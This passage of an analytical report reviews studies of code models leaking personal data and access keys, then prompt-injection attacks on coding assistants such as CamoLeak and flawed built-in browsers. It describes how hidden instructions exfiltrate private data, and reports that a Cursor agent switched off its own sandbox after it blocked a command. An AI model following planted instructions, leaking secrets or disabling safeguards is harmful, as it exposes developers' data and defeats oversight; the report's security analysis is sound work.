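
For the automatic step, Niu and colleagues used membership inference, which means judging whether a particular text was in a model's training set. Most methods assume that a model is more confident about text it has seen before. A common measure of that confidence is perplexity, which comes from the probability of the whole output:

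perplexity = P(y | p)^(−1/n)

where n is the number of tokens. If the model gives every token a probability of 0.5, the perplexity is 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time. If every token has a probability of 0.01, the perplexity is 100.

Perplexity alone is an unreliable sign of memorisation, because a model can easily predict a routine line of code it has never seen, and a random password from its training data can have high perplexity. Niu and colleagues therefore compared the outputs with one another. Their software began with two provisional groups, likely and unlikely training text, and moved an output into the "likely" group whenever this made the groups more different.

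The team tested this filter on three open models whose training data they could fully or partly check. With StarCoder, the filter kept 78% of the outputs that came from the training data, but also 66% of those that did not. With PolyCoder, it kept 72% and 69% respectively, which is hardly better than discarding outputs at random.

Later research also gives little reason to trust membership inference for this purpose. Luo and colleagues tried eight methods on texts containing email addresses. In most tests, the method ranked a random training text above a random unseen one between 50% and 60% of the time, where guessing would achieve 50%. They also found that a model's confidence in a personal detail rose with the number of hints in the prompt, in much the same way for seen and unseen text. For code, *Are AI Coders Snitches?* (2025) reports that most methods perform worse when the training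 code has been altered, although reformatting it makes little difference.

The filter in the 2023 audit therefore mainly reduced work, and probably discarded some real leaks. If it kept three-quarters of the real leaks, roughly as it did with StarCoder and PolyCoder, a full check would have found about 57 instead of 43.

### 43 leaks from 2,560 outputs

Niu and colleagues sent Codex 512 prompts and collected five short outputs for each, or 2,560 in total. The membership filter left 1,443 outputs, the GitHub search reduced these to 124, and the team confirmed 43 leaks by hand.

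The paper's abstract reports that about 8% of the prompts yielded leaks, which is 43 leaks divided by 512 prompts. But each prompt produced five outputs, so 1.7% of outputs leaked (43 of 2,560). The 8% figure is too high if any prompt leaked more than once.

The rate per output is better for comparing audits because it depends less on how often testers repeat a prompt. The two rates are easy to confuse. *A Survey on Adversarial Machine Learning for Code Data* (2024), for example, gives the result as 8% of "the test data", which a reader could take to mean 8% of outputs.

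The leaks were concentrated in a few types of data:

| Type of data | Outputs | Leaks about the person in the prompt | Leaks about someone else | Leak rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Email addresses | 220 | 2 | 7 | 4.1% |
| Phone numbers | 225 | 1 | 5 | 2.7% |
| Birth dates | 195 | 1 | 14 | 7.7% |
| Other identifiable data | 530 | 2 | 1 | 0.6% |
| Private data | 765 | 3 | 3 | 0.8% |
| Secret data | 625 | 4 | 0 | 0.6% |
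| Total | 2,560 | 13 | 30 | 1.7% |

Niu and colleagues suggest that leaks of secret data were rare because GitHub scans repositories for credentials and warns the users who published them. That may have helped, but four leaks are too few to say much about the cause.

The team also checked whether an attacker could have found the same kind of information without the model. They searched GitHub for the prompts behind the 43 leaks and read the top results. Only nine of the prompts led to personal information, which suggests that Codex made some information easier to find. The comparison is fairly weak, though, because someone looking for personal data on GitHub would search for it more directly.

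Niu and colleagues reported their findings to GitHub and OpenAI. GitHub acknowledged that users upload private content to its site and pointed to its procedure for requesting removal, but did not address the leaks from the model. OpenAI had not replied when the paper came out.

Removing a file doesn't change a model already trained on it. The procedure also helps only people who know the file exists, and many won't if someone else uploaded it.

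### Leaks about people nobody asked about

In 30 of the 43 leaks, the information was about someone other than the subject of the prompt. Niu and colleagues found that these people often appeared near the subject in the same file. For instance, a request for one customer's phone number might return the number of the next customer on the list.

The team thinks Codex may have had checks against word-for-word copying, which stopped it from giving the requested person's details but not those of other people nearby. They didn't compare results with and without such checks, so this is only a hypothesis. The choice of names could also explain some of the leaks more simply. The team took many names from lists of popular and unusual first names, and a prompt with only a common first name may not refer to a specific person, so any real detail in the output is quite likely to belong to someone else.

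For the same reason, the audit is a poor test of how well an attacker could find a chosen person's details. Only 13 of the 2,560 outputs (0.5%) gave information about the subject of the prompt. This low rate does not reduce the exposure of the other people whose details Codex produced.

Leaks about third parties also make some defences less useful. A model that refuses to discuss a named individual may still disclose that person's details in answer to another question. Unlearning, further training to make a model forget particular information, can have a similar weakness. *Mitigating Sensitive Information Leakage in LLMs4Code through Machine Unlearning* (2025) reports that unlearning cut the leak rate of the code model AIXCoder by more than half, with little loss of coding ability. But the model then became more likely to leak information that the prompt had not asked for.

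A filter that checks the output for personal data would work better here, because it doesn't depend on whose data the user requested. Model developers also need to count these leaks when they test a defence. Otherwise they could report an improvement when the model has only started to expose different people's data.

### How much the check by hand matters

Checking matches by hand limits the size of an audit. *Codebreaker* (Han, Deng and colleagues, 2025) used software to vary the prompts and verify the outputs. To verify them, it combined a program that recognises names and other personal details with a GitHub search.

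Ge and colleagues reran this method and the 2023 method, then applied their own manual review to both. The table shows these reruns alongside the original 2023 audit and their own results, which are averages per model.

| Audit | Outputs | Left after automatic filter | Left after GitHub search | Confirmed by hand | Confirmed share of outputs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Niu and colleagues, original | 2,560 | 1,443 | 124 | 43 | 1.7% |
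| Niu and colleagues, rerun | 3,850 | 1,910 | 105 | 36 | 0.9% |
| Han and colleagues, rerun | 3,620 | 1,930 | 151 | 46 | 1.3% |
| Ge and colleagues, OpenAI models | 6,000 | 1,488.7 | 301.7 | 105.7 | 1.8% |
| Ge and colleagues, DeepSeek models | 6,000 | 1,457 | 195 | 79.5 | 1.3% |

In every row, reviewers confirmed by hand only 30% to 41% of the items that passed the GitHub search. In the rerun of Codebreaker, they confirmed 46 of 151. An audit that stopped at the search would have reported more than three times as many leaks. Ge and colleagues found that automatic verification let through synthetic examples and harmless placeholders, so its results aren't comparable with hand-checked counts.

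The final counts therefore depend heavily on the reviewers' judgement. Reviewers who applied a slightly looser standard to the same matches could report a considerably higher leak rate for the same model.

Ge and colleagues report that their method found up to 2.56 times as many leaks as earlier methods. This seems to compare their average of 92.6 leaks with the 36 from the rerun of the 2023 method, but they collected many more outputs with their own method. Per output, the improvement was smaller, with about 1.65 times as many leaks as the 2023 method and 1.2 times as many as Codebreaker.

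Guo, Ma and colleagues (2025), some of whom worked on Codebreaker, report in *Patch the Leak* that commercial code models leaked about 20% less than open ones in earlier experiments, and suggest that stronger safety training explains the gap. They propose to defend models by training them against Codebreaker's attacks, but their abstract outlines an experiment and gives no results.

The 2026 audit doesn't show a clear gap between open and closed models. The results that Ge and colleagues list for each data type add up to 72 leaks for GPT-4o and 116 for GPT-4.1, which are both closed. The three open models had 74, 85 and 113.

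### Five newer models

Ge and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-OSS, as well as DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. They looked for personal data in test cases, the sample inputs programmers use to check whether their code works. They asked each model for 6,000 test cases covering 15 types of data, set in ordinary software such as business applications and games.

A judge model discarded obvious placeholders and impossible values before the GitHub search. On a sample of several hundred strings, it performed about as well as human reviewers. The judge seems a more useful first filter than the membership inference used in 2023, although it checks only whether a value looks real, not whether the tested model memorised it.

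The team confirmed an average of 105.7 leaks per OpenAI model and 79.5 per DeepSeek model. The OpenAI models refused an average of 39.3% of requests, and the DeepSeek models refused 30.9%. Among the requests the models answered, the leak rates were 2.9% (105.7/3,642) for OpenAI and 1.9% (79.5/4,146) for DeepSeek. The rates over all requests are lower because they also count refusals, which contained no leaks.

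Whether the models refused depended heavily on the form of the request, as it did for Copilot in the 2026 jailbreak study. In a separate comparison, the models refused 35% of requests made with the full method, but 70% when the team did not ask for test cases.

Leak rates varied a great deal by type of data:

| Type of data | OpenAI: leaks per model | OpenAI: rate | DeepSeek: leaks per model | DeepSeek: rate |
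| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Names | 8.7 | 2.2% | 10.0 | 2.5% |
| Postal addresses | 7.0 | 1.8% | 13.5 | 3.4% |
| Email addresses | 15.3 | 2.6% | 23.5 | 3.9% |
| Phone numbers | 4.7 | 0.8% | 2.0 | 0.3% |
| Birth dates | 10.0 | 5.0% | 4.5 | 2.3% |
| All private data | 5.3 | 0.5% | 2.5 | 0.3% |
| Usernames | 27.7 | 3.5% | 7.5 | 0.9% |
| Passwords | 12.7 | 1.6% | 6.0 | 0.8% |
| Other secret data | 14.3 | 1.2% | 10.0 | 0.8% |

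Across both families, the rate was about 2.3% for identifiable data, 0.4% for private data and 1.4% for secret data. The rate for secret data is less alarming than it sounds, because about half of the OpenAI models' "secret" leaks were usernames, which can help an attacker but do not open an account by themselves.

The birth date rates are doubtful because Ge and colleagues list 200 birth date test cases per model but report that the DeepSeek models accepted an average of 364.5. If the true number was 400, the OpenAI models' rate would be 2.5%, not 5.0%, and birth dates would no longer stand out. The entries for secret keys have a similar error.

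The totals also contain smaller inconsistencies. The individual results for the three OpenAI models add up to an average of 100.3 leaks, but the printed totals average 110.7, and the main result is 105.7. The first two figures each differ from the main result by about 5%, which doesn't affect the general finding.

Some leaks combined several details about the same person. This happened in nearly 0.5% of the test cases that involved identifiable data, or about a fifth of those with any leak. Leaking a name with a matching phone number can do more harm than leaking either alone, because a stranger could use the two to contact or impersonate someone.

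### What a match in public code proves

Ge and colleagues describe their counts as conservative lower bounds. People may have deleted or edited files since the companies collected their training data, and GitHub's search can miss files that are still there. The team also excluded every candidate they couldn't verify. Their method would probably also miss anything a model had memorised from a source outside public GitHub code.

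This reasoning supports a lower bound on memorisation only if the confirmed details really came from training, which a match alone can't prove.

Some matches may be coincidences. Sixty years contain only about 22,000 dates, and public code probably includes nearly all of them, so a search for a birth date the model invented may well find someone born on that day. This could affect the 2023 audit, where 15 of the 43 leaks were birth dates. The team searched for the first ten tokens of each output, which could include some of the surrounding code. That made a chance match less likely than for a date alone, but still possible, because short passages of code can also be predictable.

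Hints in the prompt are another possible source. Ge and colleagues added realistic examples to their requests, some based on leaks from earlier runs, and a model could copy or adapt these examples. Luo and colleagues found this problem with phone numbers as well as email addresses. Many of the correct numbers came from prompts that already contained most of the digits, for example in a fax number.

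Copying from the examples in the prompts probably doesn't explain most of the leaks in the 2026 audit. When Ge and colleagues removed the examples, they still recovered about 57 of 99 leaks. Some of the other 42 may have been copies, but refusals also rose from 35% to 58% without the examples, which would have reduced leaks anyway. The team could settle this by checking how closely each leaked detail resembled the examples in its prompt.

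Even an exact copy of a long text doesn't prove that the model was trained on it. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained models and identified 50-token passages that the models could complete from the first half. They then removed those passages from the training data and trained new models from scratch. The new models could still complete about 40% of the removed passages.

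In many cases, the data still contained near-identical copies or shorter pieces of the passage. Other passages followed a simple pattern, such as counting. When the researchers also removed approximate matches, only about 1% of the passages remained. A long match is therefore good evidence that the model saw something very similar, which is still a privacy problem for a person whose details are in the text. A match on a phone number or birth date is weaker evidence because these are much shorter.

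A matching file can also be newer than the model. Developers publish code written with AI, so a phone number that a model invented could later appear on GitHub and look like the source of a leak. Auditors could reduce this risk by counting only matches in files that existed before the model's training data was collected.

The auditors could also estimate the number of chance matches directly by having a simple program invent 6,000 plausible names, dates and addresses, then putting them through the same search and review. If they "confirmed" 30 of these invented details, about 30 of the OpenAI models' 105.7 leaks might be coincidences too. The reviewers shouldn't know which details were invented, since that could influence their decisions.

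Such a test would probably reduce the counts for names and birth dates the most, and barely change those for access keys or for several matching details about one person. At least some of the confirmed leaks therefore probably came from memory, but neither audit can show how many.

### Why similar rates don't show a trend

The 2023 rate of 1.7% is close to the 2026 rates of 1.8% and 1.3%, but this is weak evidence that little has changed, because the two audits used different models and different ways of drawing out personal data. A 2023 output was also a fragment of about ten tokens, while a 2026 test case can contain several pieces of information.

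The rerun of the 2023 method allows a somewhat fairer comparison. Ge and colleagues left out several types of data that rarely appear in code, such as gender and education. Without those types, the original audit found 42 leaks in 2,030 outputs, or 2.1%. The newer audit, using the same method, found 36 in 3,850, or 0.9%.

This could mean newer models leak less, but the method may also have suited Codex better. Niu and colleagues first tried about 200 prompts on Codex, studied which ones produced leaks and used the results to improve the rest. Prompts developed on one model often work less well on another. Different people also reviewed the matches, and GitHub's contents changed between the two audits.

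To measure a trend, one team would have to test older and newer models with several methods and review all the outputs by the same standard. Some of the methods would have to be designed for the newer models, because otherwise the older models would look worse than they are.

### Tests of models, not finished products

Niu and colleagues sent their prompts to Codex through OpenAI's API, not through Copilot. Ge and colleagues also tested models directly, with their default settings. The instructions and filters in a coding assistant could block some of the leaks. Copilot's filter for email addresses might stop most of the email leaks in these audits, but not the leaks of names or birth dates.

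Cheng and colleagues obtained 54 real email addresses from Copilot, so a finished product can still leak personal data. It might even disclose details that a direct test of the model would miss, because it adds the developer's files to the context, and these could resemble the training code that contained those details. Testers could measure the product's overall effect by sending the same requests to a model directly and through an assistant that uses it, then comparing the number of confirmed leaks.

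## Passwords and access keys recalled by code models

Many of the names and birth dates in the audits of 2023 and 2026 could have matched a real person by chance. A chance match is almost impossible for a long random access key, so keys are a better test of what a model has memorised. Code models reproduce real keys from public code, and at least three fairly recent models seem to have done so. But no published test appears to have shown a commercial assistant giving out someone's working private key.

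### How keys get into training data

Programs use keys to log in to other services, such as a payment processor or a database. Developers should store these keys separately from the code, but some write them into the code and then publish it. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) counted 28.65 million new credentials in public GitHub commits (saved changes to code) in 2025, 34% more than in 2024. GitGuardian sells tools that find exposed credentials, and some of the strings it counted would not open an account.

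Coding assistants have added to the problem. In 2025, 3.2% of commits made with Claude Code exposed a credential, compared with 1.5% of all public commits. The gap had closed by December, and GitGuardian points out that developers still decide what to publish.

GitHub's push protection blocks many common types of credential before they become public. It is less useful for new services, whose keys it may not recognise yet. GitGuardian gives DeepSeek as an example. It found 113,000 new DeepSeek keys in public code in 2025.

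Keys also reach models through ordinary web pages. *Research finds 12,000 ‘Live’ API Keys and Passwords in DeepSeek's Training Data* (Leon, 2025) describes a scan of Common Crawl, a public web archive that many companies use for training. Truffle Security searched 2.67 billion pages and found 11,908 credentials that still worked, spread over 2.76 million pages. The title overstates the evidence, because DeepSeek has not published its training data and may have removed some of these pages.

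### Why repetition matters

Each time a passage comes up in training, the model's parameters shift slightly to make that passage more likely. A model can predict most code from patterns common to other code. A random key follows no pattern, so the model has to memorize it, which usually takes more than one appearance.

Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, measured the effect of repetition in OLMo-3 32B, an open model with public training data. Python functions that the model reproduced almost word for word had an average of 4.76 near-copies in the training data they examined, compared with 0.22 for functions it failed to reproduce.

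Salerno, Al-Kaswan and Izadi (2025), in *How Much Do Code Language Models Remember?*, tested StarCoder2, an open code model, only on Java passages with more than three duplicates in its training data. The largest version correctly completed 54.9% of them. The rate for training data in general would be far lower, because most of it is not repeated so often.

Of the working credentials exposed in Common Crawl, 63% appeared on more than one page, and one key appeared 57,029 times. But the most repeated keys are often the least sensitive, such as sample keys from a manual. A private key that a developer published once by mistake could do more damage, but a model is less likely to recall it.

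### Why a key is better evidence than an email address

A test key for the payment company Stripe contains 24 random characters, each of which can be any of 62 letters and digits. The number of possible keys is

62²⁴ ≈ 10⁴³

If GitHub holds a million different keys of this type and a model generates a billion at random, the expected number of matches is 10⁶ × 10⁹ / 10⁴³, or 10⁻²⁸. By contrast, a simple naming rule produced almost half of the email addresses in the Enron test from the domain and some examples.

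Code models also assign different probabilities to real and invented keys. Nie, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding Secret Memorization in Code LLMs Through Token-Level Characterization*, found that StarCoder2's confidence was low for the first few tokens of a real key and then rose quickly. By the tenth token, it gave the next token a probability above 0.9 in all 100 real Google keys. Its confidence in invented keys varied widely. Token probabilities multiply across a key, so twenty tokens at 0.95 each have a combined probability of 36%, while twenty at 0.4 have about one in 90 million.

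The calculation for Stripe keys assumes that the keys a model invents are unrelated to those on GitHub, but AI-written code weakens this assumption. *Open-Source Intelligence for Code Provenance and the Security Patterns* (2026) reports that models writing login code tend to insert a made-up value where a secret belongs. If that code reaches GitHub, the value can later look like the source of a leak. This was a minor concern in 2023, but it matters for tests of current models.

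### What Copilot and CodeWhisperer produced in 2023

In *Your Code Secret Belongs to Me*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) tested GitHub Copilot and Amazon CodeWhisperer (later absorbed into Amazon Q) in July and August 2023. Early in 2024 they added two open models and two chatbots. They gave all six systems 900 completion tasks based on public code, 50 for each of 18 types of credential. (This is a different team from Huang, Shao and Chang, who studied email addresses.)

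Later papers often misdescribe the results. For example, Nie and colleagues write that Copilot generated 2,702 hard-coded credentials and CodeWhisperer 129. These figures count strings that have the right length and characters and look random. Huang and colleagues found only 200 of Copilot's strings and 18 of CodeWhisperer's on GitHub.

| Tool | Suggestions | Well-formed keys | Found on GitHub | Share of well-formed keys found |
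| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Copilot | 8,127 | 2,702 | 200 | 7.4% |
| CodeWhisperer | 736 | 129 | 18 | 14.0% |
| Code Llama | 194 | 100 | 24 | 24.0% |
| Stable Code | 70 | 52 | 11 | 21.2% |
| Gemini | 551 | 445 | 8 | 1.8% |
| ChatGPT | 353 | 96 | 4 | 4.2% |

Copilot's count is much larger mainly because it offered up to ten suggestions per task, while CodeWhisperer offered one. Keys found on GitHub made up 2.5% of Copilot's suggestions and 2.4% of CodeWhisperer's, so the two products leaked at almost the same rate. About 81% of Gemini's suggestions were well formed, but hardly any of those were on GitHub, so the right format is little evidence of a leak.

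Of Copilot's 200 matches, 103 were the key that belonged in the file and 97 were keys from elsewhere. A developer could therefore receive a stranger's key while working on an unrelated project.

A key on GitHub may no longer work, and an outsider can only find out by trying it. Huang and colleagues tried only three types of test key, which developers use to simulate payments without moving money. Two keys worked, but both were sample keys that Stripe prints in its own documentation, so they gave nobody access to a private account. Most of the six tools produced them. The team left the other 15 types untested for ethical reasons, so some of those keys may have worked too.

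Nie and colleagues later obtained 1,076 "real" secrets from five open models, compared with 230 when they used the earlier team's method. They counted a key as real if it worked or if they found it on GitHub, so the total includes keys that may no longer work. The five models may also have produced some of the same keys. Nie and colleagues' method uses token probabilities, which commercial assistants generally don't show their users.

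### Models trained on known keys

Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Secrets Extraction Against Black-Box LLMs*, studied models that reveal only their answers, as most commercial assistants do. In a controlled test, they created 500 keys, 100 for each of five services, trained three small open models on them, and then tried to recover the keys. Because they knew every key, they could tell with certainty which outputs were correct.

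| Model | Keys recovered per 100, best simpler method | Keys recovered per 100, new method | Relative gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-Coder 7B | 28.0 | 35.0 | 25.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 30.0 | 35.0 | 16.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 44.2 | 49.4 | 11.8% |

The paper's introduction lists the improvement over earlier methods as up to 57.1%, but its conclusion gives 25.0%, which matches these averages. Gains were bigger for some services, though the biggest, 66.7%, was a rise from only three keys to five. In absolute terms, the new method recovered about five to seven more keys per hundred.

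Even these models mostly generated fake keys. Only 2% to 24% of the well-formed candidates were real, depending on the service. An attacker without a list of real keys would have to test every candidate, and the service might notice.

The recovery rates of 35% to 49% are a poor guide to commercial models. Zhao and colleagues finished training their models on a tiny dataset in which every example contained a key. In commercial training, each key is mixed with a vast amount of other text, and further training follows, which can weaken memorisation. When Salerno and colleagues trained StarCoder2 on another 20,000 Java files, the share of the earlier passages that it could complete fell from 54.9% to 23.5%. However, commercial models are probably much larger than the three that Zhao and colleagues tested, and larger models generally memorise more.

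The test is much closer to the situation of a company that fine-tunes a small model on its own code. Private repositories are about six times as likely as public ones to contain hard-coded credentials, according to GitGuardian. Salerno and colleagues also found that small models leak more of their fine-tuning data than large ones do. Such a company has good reason to scan its code for keys before training, even if commercial models turn out to leak very few.

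### Six keys from deployed models

Zhao and colleagues also tested three deployed models. Qwen3-27B returned two DeepSeek keys and one Google key, GPT-Codex 5.3 returned one DeepSeek key, and Claude Haiku 4.5 returned two DeepSeek keys. The team found all six keys in public code on GitHub and masked them in the paper.

This is fairly good evidence that the models can output keys that exist in public code, but weak evidence of how often they do. The paper presents the keys as representative examples and does not give the number of attempts. Finding six keys among 60 candidates would be alarming, but if there were 60,000 candidates, an attacker would have to sort through a great many made-up keys. The team also did not check whether any of the keys worked, again for ethical reasons.

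The source of the keys is also uncertain. Zhao and colleagues do not report when the matching files appeared, so models may have invented some of the keys, which developers then published in AI-written code. Five of the six keys were for DeepSeek. Many DeepSeek keys leaked in 2025, so the models may have memorised these five, but AI-written examples are also likely to use a recent and popular service.

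DeepSeek and Google know which keys they issued, so they could resolve much of this without anyone using a key. If they had issued all six before the model developers collected their training data, memorisation would be by far the most likely explanation. The testers would also have to confirm that the models had no web access, since a coding agent can look up a key published online instead of recalling it.

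### What is known about memorisation in current models

Other work from 2026 makes it likely that current models memorise some of the code they are trained on. Meeus and colleagues compared four open models before and after training on particular functions. They counted a function as memorised only if the later version reproduced it and the earlier one didn't. By this standard, the models had memorised 0.3% to 1.0% of the functions almost word for word.

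This comparison greatly changed the results. The later version of OLMo-3 32B reproduced 1.6% of one set of Python functions nearly word for word, but the earlier version already reproduced 1.2%. Only 0.5% met the stricter standard.

The models reproduced the behaviour of another 0.3% to 3.4% of functions using differently written code. This could expose a company's trade secrets, but it matters little for keys, because a key with one wrong character is useless.

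Commercial models also memorise long passages of text. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports that researchers extracted entire books, nearly word for word, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A commercial model's safeguards therefore do not always stop it from reproducing memorised text. However, popular books and passages from them appear in many places, unlike most private keys.

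A model can also memorise text that no one could extract, even by prompting it repeatedly. Cooper and colleagues found that a 50-token book passage could count as memorised by Llama 3.1 70B even when the model's probability of producing it was as low as 10⁻²⁷, because comparable unseen text was less likely still. Failing to extract a key is therefore not evidence that the model never memorised it, although a key that nobody can extract does no harm.

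### Keeping keys out of models and answers

Model developers can scan their training data and delete the credentials they find. This works best for keys with a distinctive format, since ordinary passwords can look like any other text. About 45% of the credentials that GitGuardian found in 2025 were generic, meaning that its software could not tie them to a specific service. Scanning also does not fix an existing model, which the developer would have to retrain.

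Removing repeated text (deduplication) also helps, but the same key can appear in files that otherwise have little in common. The key that Truffle Security found 57,029 times was spread over 1,871 subdomains, so removing duplicate pages could still leave many copies. A developer with software that can find the key could delete every copy rather than keep one.

Copilot's output filter covers hard-coded credentials as well as email addresses. Such a filter has to check every suggestion, and ordinary passwords are as hard for it to detect as they are for a scan of the training data.

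Huang and colleagues tested a different defence, the optional filters that block suggestions matching public code, and concluded that they barely reduce the leakage of memorised keys. This is right for CodeWhisperer, whose results hardly changed, but seems too pessimistic for Copilot. With the filter on, Copilot's well-formed keys fell from 2,702 to 1,396, and the share of them that the team found on GitHub fell from about 7% to 5%. The number found on GitHub must therefore have dropped by about two-thirds, from 200 to roughly 70. That is a useful reduction, but 70 leaked keys are still too many to rely on a filter alone.

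### Cancelling exposed keys

Revoking a key, which means cancelling it with the service that issued it, stops it from working, even though a model may still output it. Deleting the file that contains the key from GitHub leaves the key valid, and other people may already have copied it.

While a key remains on GitHub, an attacker can find it more easily by searching the site than by prompting a model. A model that has memorized the key adds the most danger when the owner has deleted the file but left the key active. This may be common, because owners are slow to revoke keys. GitGuardian retested credentials that it had confirmed as valid in 2022, and more than 64% still worked in January 2026.

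The services that issue keys can act faster than individual owners. Truffle Security approached the services with the most affected users instead of contacting the owners of almost 12,000 credentials. According to Leon, the services revoked or replaced several thousand keys. However, cancelling a key without warning can break every program that depends on it.

Keys that expire automatically reduce the need for such emergency action. Companies usually collect training data months before they release a model, so a key that lasts 30 days will normally have expired before anyone can ask the model for it.

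## Private code and secrets leaking from a working session

A coding assistant may be able to send a stranger a key from the project a developer is working on. Such a key is probably still in use, whereas one that a model reproduces from its training data may have expired long ago. In 2025 a security researcher extracted secrets from private repositories through GitHub Copilot Chat. In October 2026 a team reported that one click in OpenAI's Codex, VS Code or Claude Desktop could expose any file on a developer's computer.

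Nobody appears to have reported real attacks that used either set of flaws. In controlled tests, though, hidden instructions and poisoned projects often worked, and neither the models nor the permission prompts stopped them reliably. The best protection is probably to keep real secrets and open network access away from an agent working on unfamiliar code.

### Three conditions for a leak

In *GitHub Copilot Chat*, the software developer Simon Willison explained an earlier flaw, from 2024, as a combination of three features: the assistant could access private data, read material from untrusted sources, and display images from the web. Images matter because a browser requests each one from a web address, and that address can carry data.

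The same structure applies to coding assistants in general:

| Condition | Examples | What happens without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Private data within reach | An open file, another private repository, a folder of access keys | Hidden instructions may still work, but there is nothing secret to send |
| Untrusted material | A web page, a stranger's bug report, a downloaded project | The attacker has no way to influence the session |
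| A way to send information out | A command that contacts a server, an image, a link the developer clicks | The assistant may collect a secret, but the attacker never receives it |

A leak needs every step to succeed, so its probability is a product:

P(leak) = P(read) × P(follow) × P(reach) × P(send)

For a secret to leak this way, the assistant must read hostile material, follow its instructions, reach the secret and send it out. The chance of a leak is the product of the chances of each step, given that the earlier steps succeeded. In a hypothetical case where the assistant has already read a hostile file, if it follows the instructions 60% of the time, reaches a secret in 50% of those cases and then sends it out in 80%, the chance of a leak is 24%. Closing every way out reduces this to zero, even if the model is just as easy to fool, but closing only some may achieve very little because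 an attacker needs only one.

Blocking the leak does not prevent other damage. Hidden instructions could still make an agent delete files or recommend a malicious software package.

### CamoLeak

In June 2025 Omer Mayraz of Legit Security found a flaw in Copilot Chat on GitHub's website. The company's *CamoLeak* rates the flaw 9.6 out of 10 on CVSS, the standard severity scale for software flaws.

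The attacker hid instructions in the description of a pull request, a proposed change to a project's code. To trigger them, the victim only had to ask Copilot about that pull request. Copilot worked with the victim's permissions, so it could read private repositories the attacker could not open. Mayraz extracted private source code in tests, and SecurityWeek's *GitHub Copilot Chat Flaw Leaked Data From Private Repositories* reports that the extracted data also included keys for Amazon's cloud service and details of undisclosed security flaws.

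To prevent this kind of leak, GitHub's website blocks images from outside servers unless they pass through Camo, a relay that accepts only addresses GitHub has signed. Mayraz found a way to send private text out in requests that Camo accepted. GitHub had fixed the 2024 flaw by disabling images from untrusted domains, but that kind of limit could not stop CamoLeak because the requests went to GitHub's own domain.

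GitHub then turned off all images in Copilot Chat. According to Legit Security, GitHub reported that the fix was in place by 14 August 2025. This blocked one route for data to leave but did not change the other two conditions, since an assistant that reviews pull requests has to read text from strangers. Turning off images would also not, by itself, stop another version that Mayraz had demonstrated, in which the victim clicked a link that contained the data.

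Legit Security describes only its own tests, but that is weak evidence that nobody else used the flaw. The images were invisible, so a victim would have had little reason to suspect anything. GitHub could probably learn more from its server records.

STAR Labs' *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Code* (2026) lists another, later Copilot Chat vulnerability of this general type, from June 2026, in which an insecure default setting could disclose information over a network. It scored 6.5 on the same scale and required some action by the user. Microsoft has fixed it, and the listing records no exploitation.

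### Browsers built into coding tools

Many coding tools now include a browser so the agent can preview web applications or read documentation. An ordinary browser treats every page as hostile, but the tools' makers relaxed some of the usual rules to make their built-in browsers more useful to the agent, according to *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (Zorz, 2026). On 29 October 2026, Forever Security, which sells monitoring for AI agents, reported that these changes had created flaws in five products.

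Cornelißen (2026), in *Eingebaute Browser in KI-Tools angreifbar*, checked the status of each flaw a day later:

| Tool | What an attacker could do | What the developer had to do | Status on 30 October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Codex | Read any file on the computer and send it out | Click a link to a page in a hostile project | No fix; OpenAI had not answered the report of 27 July |
| VS Code | The same | The same | No fix; Microsoft had declined the report of 10 September |
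| Claude Desktop | The same | The same | Unclear; Anthropic declined one report and accepted another |
| Cursor | Run a program with the developer's privileges | Open a hostile page and press Enter | Cursor released a fix on 1 October |
| GitHub Copilot | Display a false web address | Open a hostile page and believe the address | GitHub released a fix on 13 October |

On the researchers' own machine, the file-reading attack collected developer tokens, configuration files with secrets, and SSH keys, which open connections to other computers. VS Code and Claude Desktop restricted local pages to the project folder, but the restriction did not cover every script a page could start. Codex had no such restriction.

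In the file-reading attack, the model only offers a link while setting up the project. Code on the linked page then reads the files and sends them out. Training the model to ignore hidden instructions would therefore barely help, so the companies have to fix the browser instead.

The Cursor flaw was a prompt injection. A page used a harmless-looking button to pass hidden instructions to the agent, and the developer approved the resulting command with one keypress. Cursor's sandbox, a restricted environment for running commands, blocked the first attempt. The agent then turned the sandbox off and tried again, although nothing on the page told it to. The researchers' command only opened the calculator, so they showed that an attacker could run a program but did not show a loss of data.

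Cornelißen considers the file-reading flaws the most dangerous of the five. Cursor's flaw was arguably just as serious before the fix, because a program with the developer's privileges can read the same files and do much more. It worked only with some models, though. Neither Cornelißen nor Zorz gives severity scores. The Copilot flaw exposed no files by itself, but it could have helped an attacker collect passwords through a fake login page.

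Criminals seem to have started targeting coding agents in related ways. Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable*, published a week before the browser findings, describes malware on a customer's computer that planted an instruction file where an agent might read it. This is one incident, reported by a company that sells protection against such attacks, and the company describes it as an attempt.

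### Who is responsible after a user clicks "Trust"

Microsoft and Anthropic both declined Forever Security's reports, citing Workspace Trust, a prompt that asks developers whether they trust a project folder. On this view, a developer who trusts a hostile project has already accepted the risk.

Gal Weizman, who wrote up the research, told Zorz that developers always accept the prompt because the tools are unusable otherwise, so it "provides zero protection to the user".

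The companies' argument is reasonable for projects that contain programs. A developer who trusts a project and runs its code already gives that code access to the computer, so a flaw in the browser may add little risk. The prompt also protects someone who opens an unfamiliar project only to read it, and Weizman gives no figures for how often people accept it.

But Weizman has the better argument about these flaws. VS Code and Claude Desktop tried to confine local pages to the project folder, which would have been pointless if trusting a project meant sharing the whole disk. The confinement failed, and the user's earlier decision to trust the project doesn't change that. Anthropic's position is also hard to defend because the company accepted an equivalent report from Noma Security that arrived one day after Forever Security's.

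### How often agents run a stranger's commands

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Your AI, My Shell*, measured how often hidden instructions made Cursor and GitHub Copilot run harmful commands. They put the instructions in coding rule files, which developers often download to tell an assistant which style and libraries to use. They wrote 314 instructions, based on a public catalogue of attackers' methods, and ran 2,826 tests. Both products had permission to run commands without the user's approval.

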